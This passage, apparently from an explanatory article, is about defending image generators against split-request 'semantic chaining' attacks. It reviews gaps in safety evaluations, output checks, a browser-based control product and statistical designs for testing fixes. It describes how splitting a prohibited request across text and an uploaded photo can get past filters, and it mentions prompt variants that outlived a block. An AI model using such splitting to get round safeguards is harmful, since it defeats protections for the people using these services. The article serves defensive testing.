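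OpenAI's results also leave out false alarms. In the April card, a blocked picture counts as a safe outcome, so a check that blocked every picture would score 100%. In September, OpenAI divided results into safe pictures, blocked requests and unsafe pictures that no check stopped, but had no separate category for safe pictures that a check wrongly blocked. Both tests used only prompts meant to produce prohibited images, so they could not show how often the checks interfere with ordinary use.

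In outside tests, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged nearly all of Lv and colleagues' harmful picture sets, but also about a third of the harmless ones.

An output check may also miss harm that depends on a whole series of pictures or on facts outside the picture. Giving the check the request can help, as it did for Peng and colleagues' automated judge of edited pictures. The system could give the check the description from intent reconstruction and still wait until the picture exists before blocking anything.

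A provider that checks finished images pays to generate pictures it then blocks, and it also has to choose what kind of check to run. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a text safety model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content violates it, so a developer can change the policy without training a new classifier. But OpenAI warns that the model can take a lot of time and computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

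A larger model may not be worth the extra cost. The two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard both had an F1 score of 82.9% on one moderation benchmark, and the smaller one scored slightly higher on another (79.9% compared with 79.3%). These were text benchmarks, so a provider would have to repeat the comparison on images.

### NeuralTrust's browser control

NeuralTrust sells TrustLens, a control that runs in an employee's browser. Pignati says it monitors search bars and input fields and blocks requests that break an organisation's policy before they reach the AI service. He calls this kind of intervention "the only effective way" to keep exploits such as semantic chaining from reaching a vulnerable model.

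The defences above contradict that claim if "effective" means preventing prohibited pictures. Think-twice prompting stopped most of the sequences in its test, and output image checks block many prohibited pictures after the model has generated them. Pignati might mean only that a request must be stopped before it reaches the model, but a provider's own upstream check can do that, and so can a session monitor that runs before generation.

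Pignati's other advice also conflicts with the claim. In his checklist for companies, he recommends tracking intent over a whole session and scanning generated images for prohibited content. He also says that TrustGuard, another NeuralTrust product, blocks a chain of requests before the final image.

As Pignati describes it, TrustLens is a browser control that monitors what people type, so it may miss requests split between words and pictures. In the hedgehog example, it would receive "put this in its paw" but couldn't identify the umbrella without access to the uploaded photograph. It also covers only browsers where an organisation has installed it, so it can't protect a public image service from users on their own devices or from software that sends requests directly.

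The control could still be useful to an employer, which can't change the filters on someone else's image service but can restrict what its staff send there. To judge TrustLens, a buyer would need to know how often it catches split requests and how often it wrongly flags ordinary work.

### How to test a fix

After changing its checks, a provider can test whether split requests produce fewer prohibited images and whether harmless editing still works. It can request each test image both as a whole and in steps, and pair each prohibited image with a permitted one that is otherwise similar.

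| Intended picture | Whole request | Split request |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog holding an umbrella (prohibited) | Measures the baseline | Measures how much splitting adds |
| Hedgehog holding a sunflower (permitted) | Measures ordinary false alarms | Tests whether the fix blocks splitting itself |

The permitted split requests are especially important because, without them, a check that rejected every message with a second picture would look like an excellent defence. The test also needs a sample of ordinary traffic, because near-copies of harmful requests are much harder to judge than most of what people send.

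Confirming a low false alarm rate takes many harmless test requests. If a check blocks none of n such requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred requests therefore cannot show that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a false alarm.

To test a fix, the provider should send the same cases to the old and new versions. OpenAI did this for Images 2.5 and compared the results with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases whose outcome changed. Suppose a provider sends 200 prohibited split requests to both versions. Only the old version produces a prohibited picture in 14 cases, and only the new version does in 4. If the fix made no difference, the 18 changed cases would divide at least this unevenly about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

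The number of test requests a provider needs depends on how often its service fails. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement and tests the old and new versions on separate sets of requests. It needs about 40 requests per version to detect a fall in the failure rate from 60% to 30%, but about 7,000 per version to detect a fall from 1.64% to 1.09%, the difference between Images 2.0 and the larger Images 2.5 model. Sending the same requests to both versions can reduce these numbers if the results tend to agree.

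Testing many categories can also make chance differences look like real ones. OpenAI's September results allow 60 comparisons with Images 2.0, across two models, three outcomes and ten rows. If nothing had changed, about three of these would still appear significant at the 5% level. OpenAI notes that it did not adjust for this, so a provider should decide in advance which comparison will determine whether a fix worked.

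Each case also needs several attempts, with equal numbers for whole and split requests. Testers should rerun the old version alongside the new one so that they don't mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the fix, as may have happened in the think-twice test. Repeated attempts can't replace a wide range of cases, because successes tend to cluster on the same requests. Some cases should be new to the team that built the fix, since Mindgard found that a small variation still worked on ChatGPT after OpenAI had blocked the original prompt.

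For every attempt, the provider should record which check acted, whether the model drew the requested edit and whether the result was prohibited. A single attack success rate could hide whether an attempt failed because a check stopped it or only because the model misunderstood the request.

That difference matters when the image model changes. OpenAI released new image models in April, September and November 2026 and promoted the later ones partly for better editing. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a customer praises the model for making a meaningful edit without losing the character or composition of the original. OpenAI says Images 2.6 allows more precise changes while keeping details consistent.

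A more capable editing model can make a defence less effective even if the checks stay the same. In Ye and colleagues' test, 53 harmful requests passed the strict check, but 35 of them did not produce a seriously harmful edit. A better model might complete many of those 35, so a provider should repeat the whole test whenever it changes either the checks or the model.
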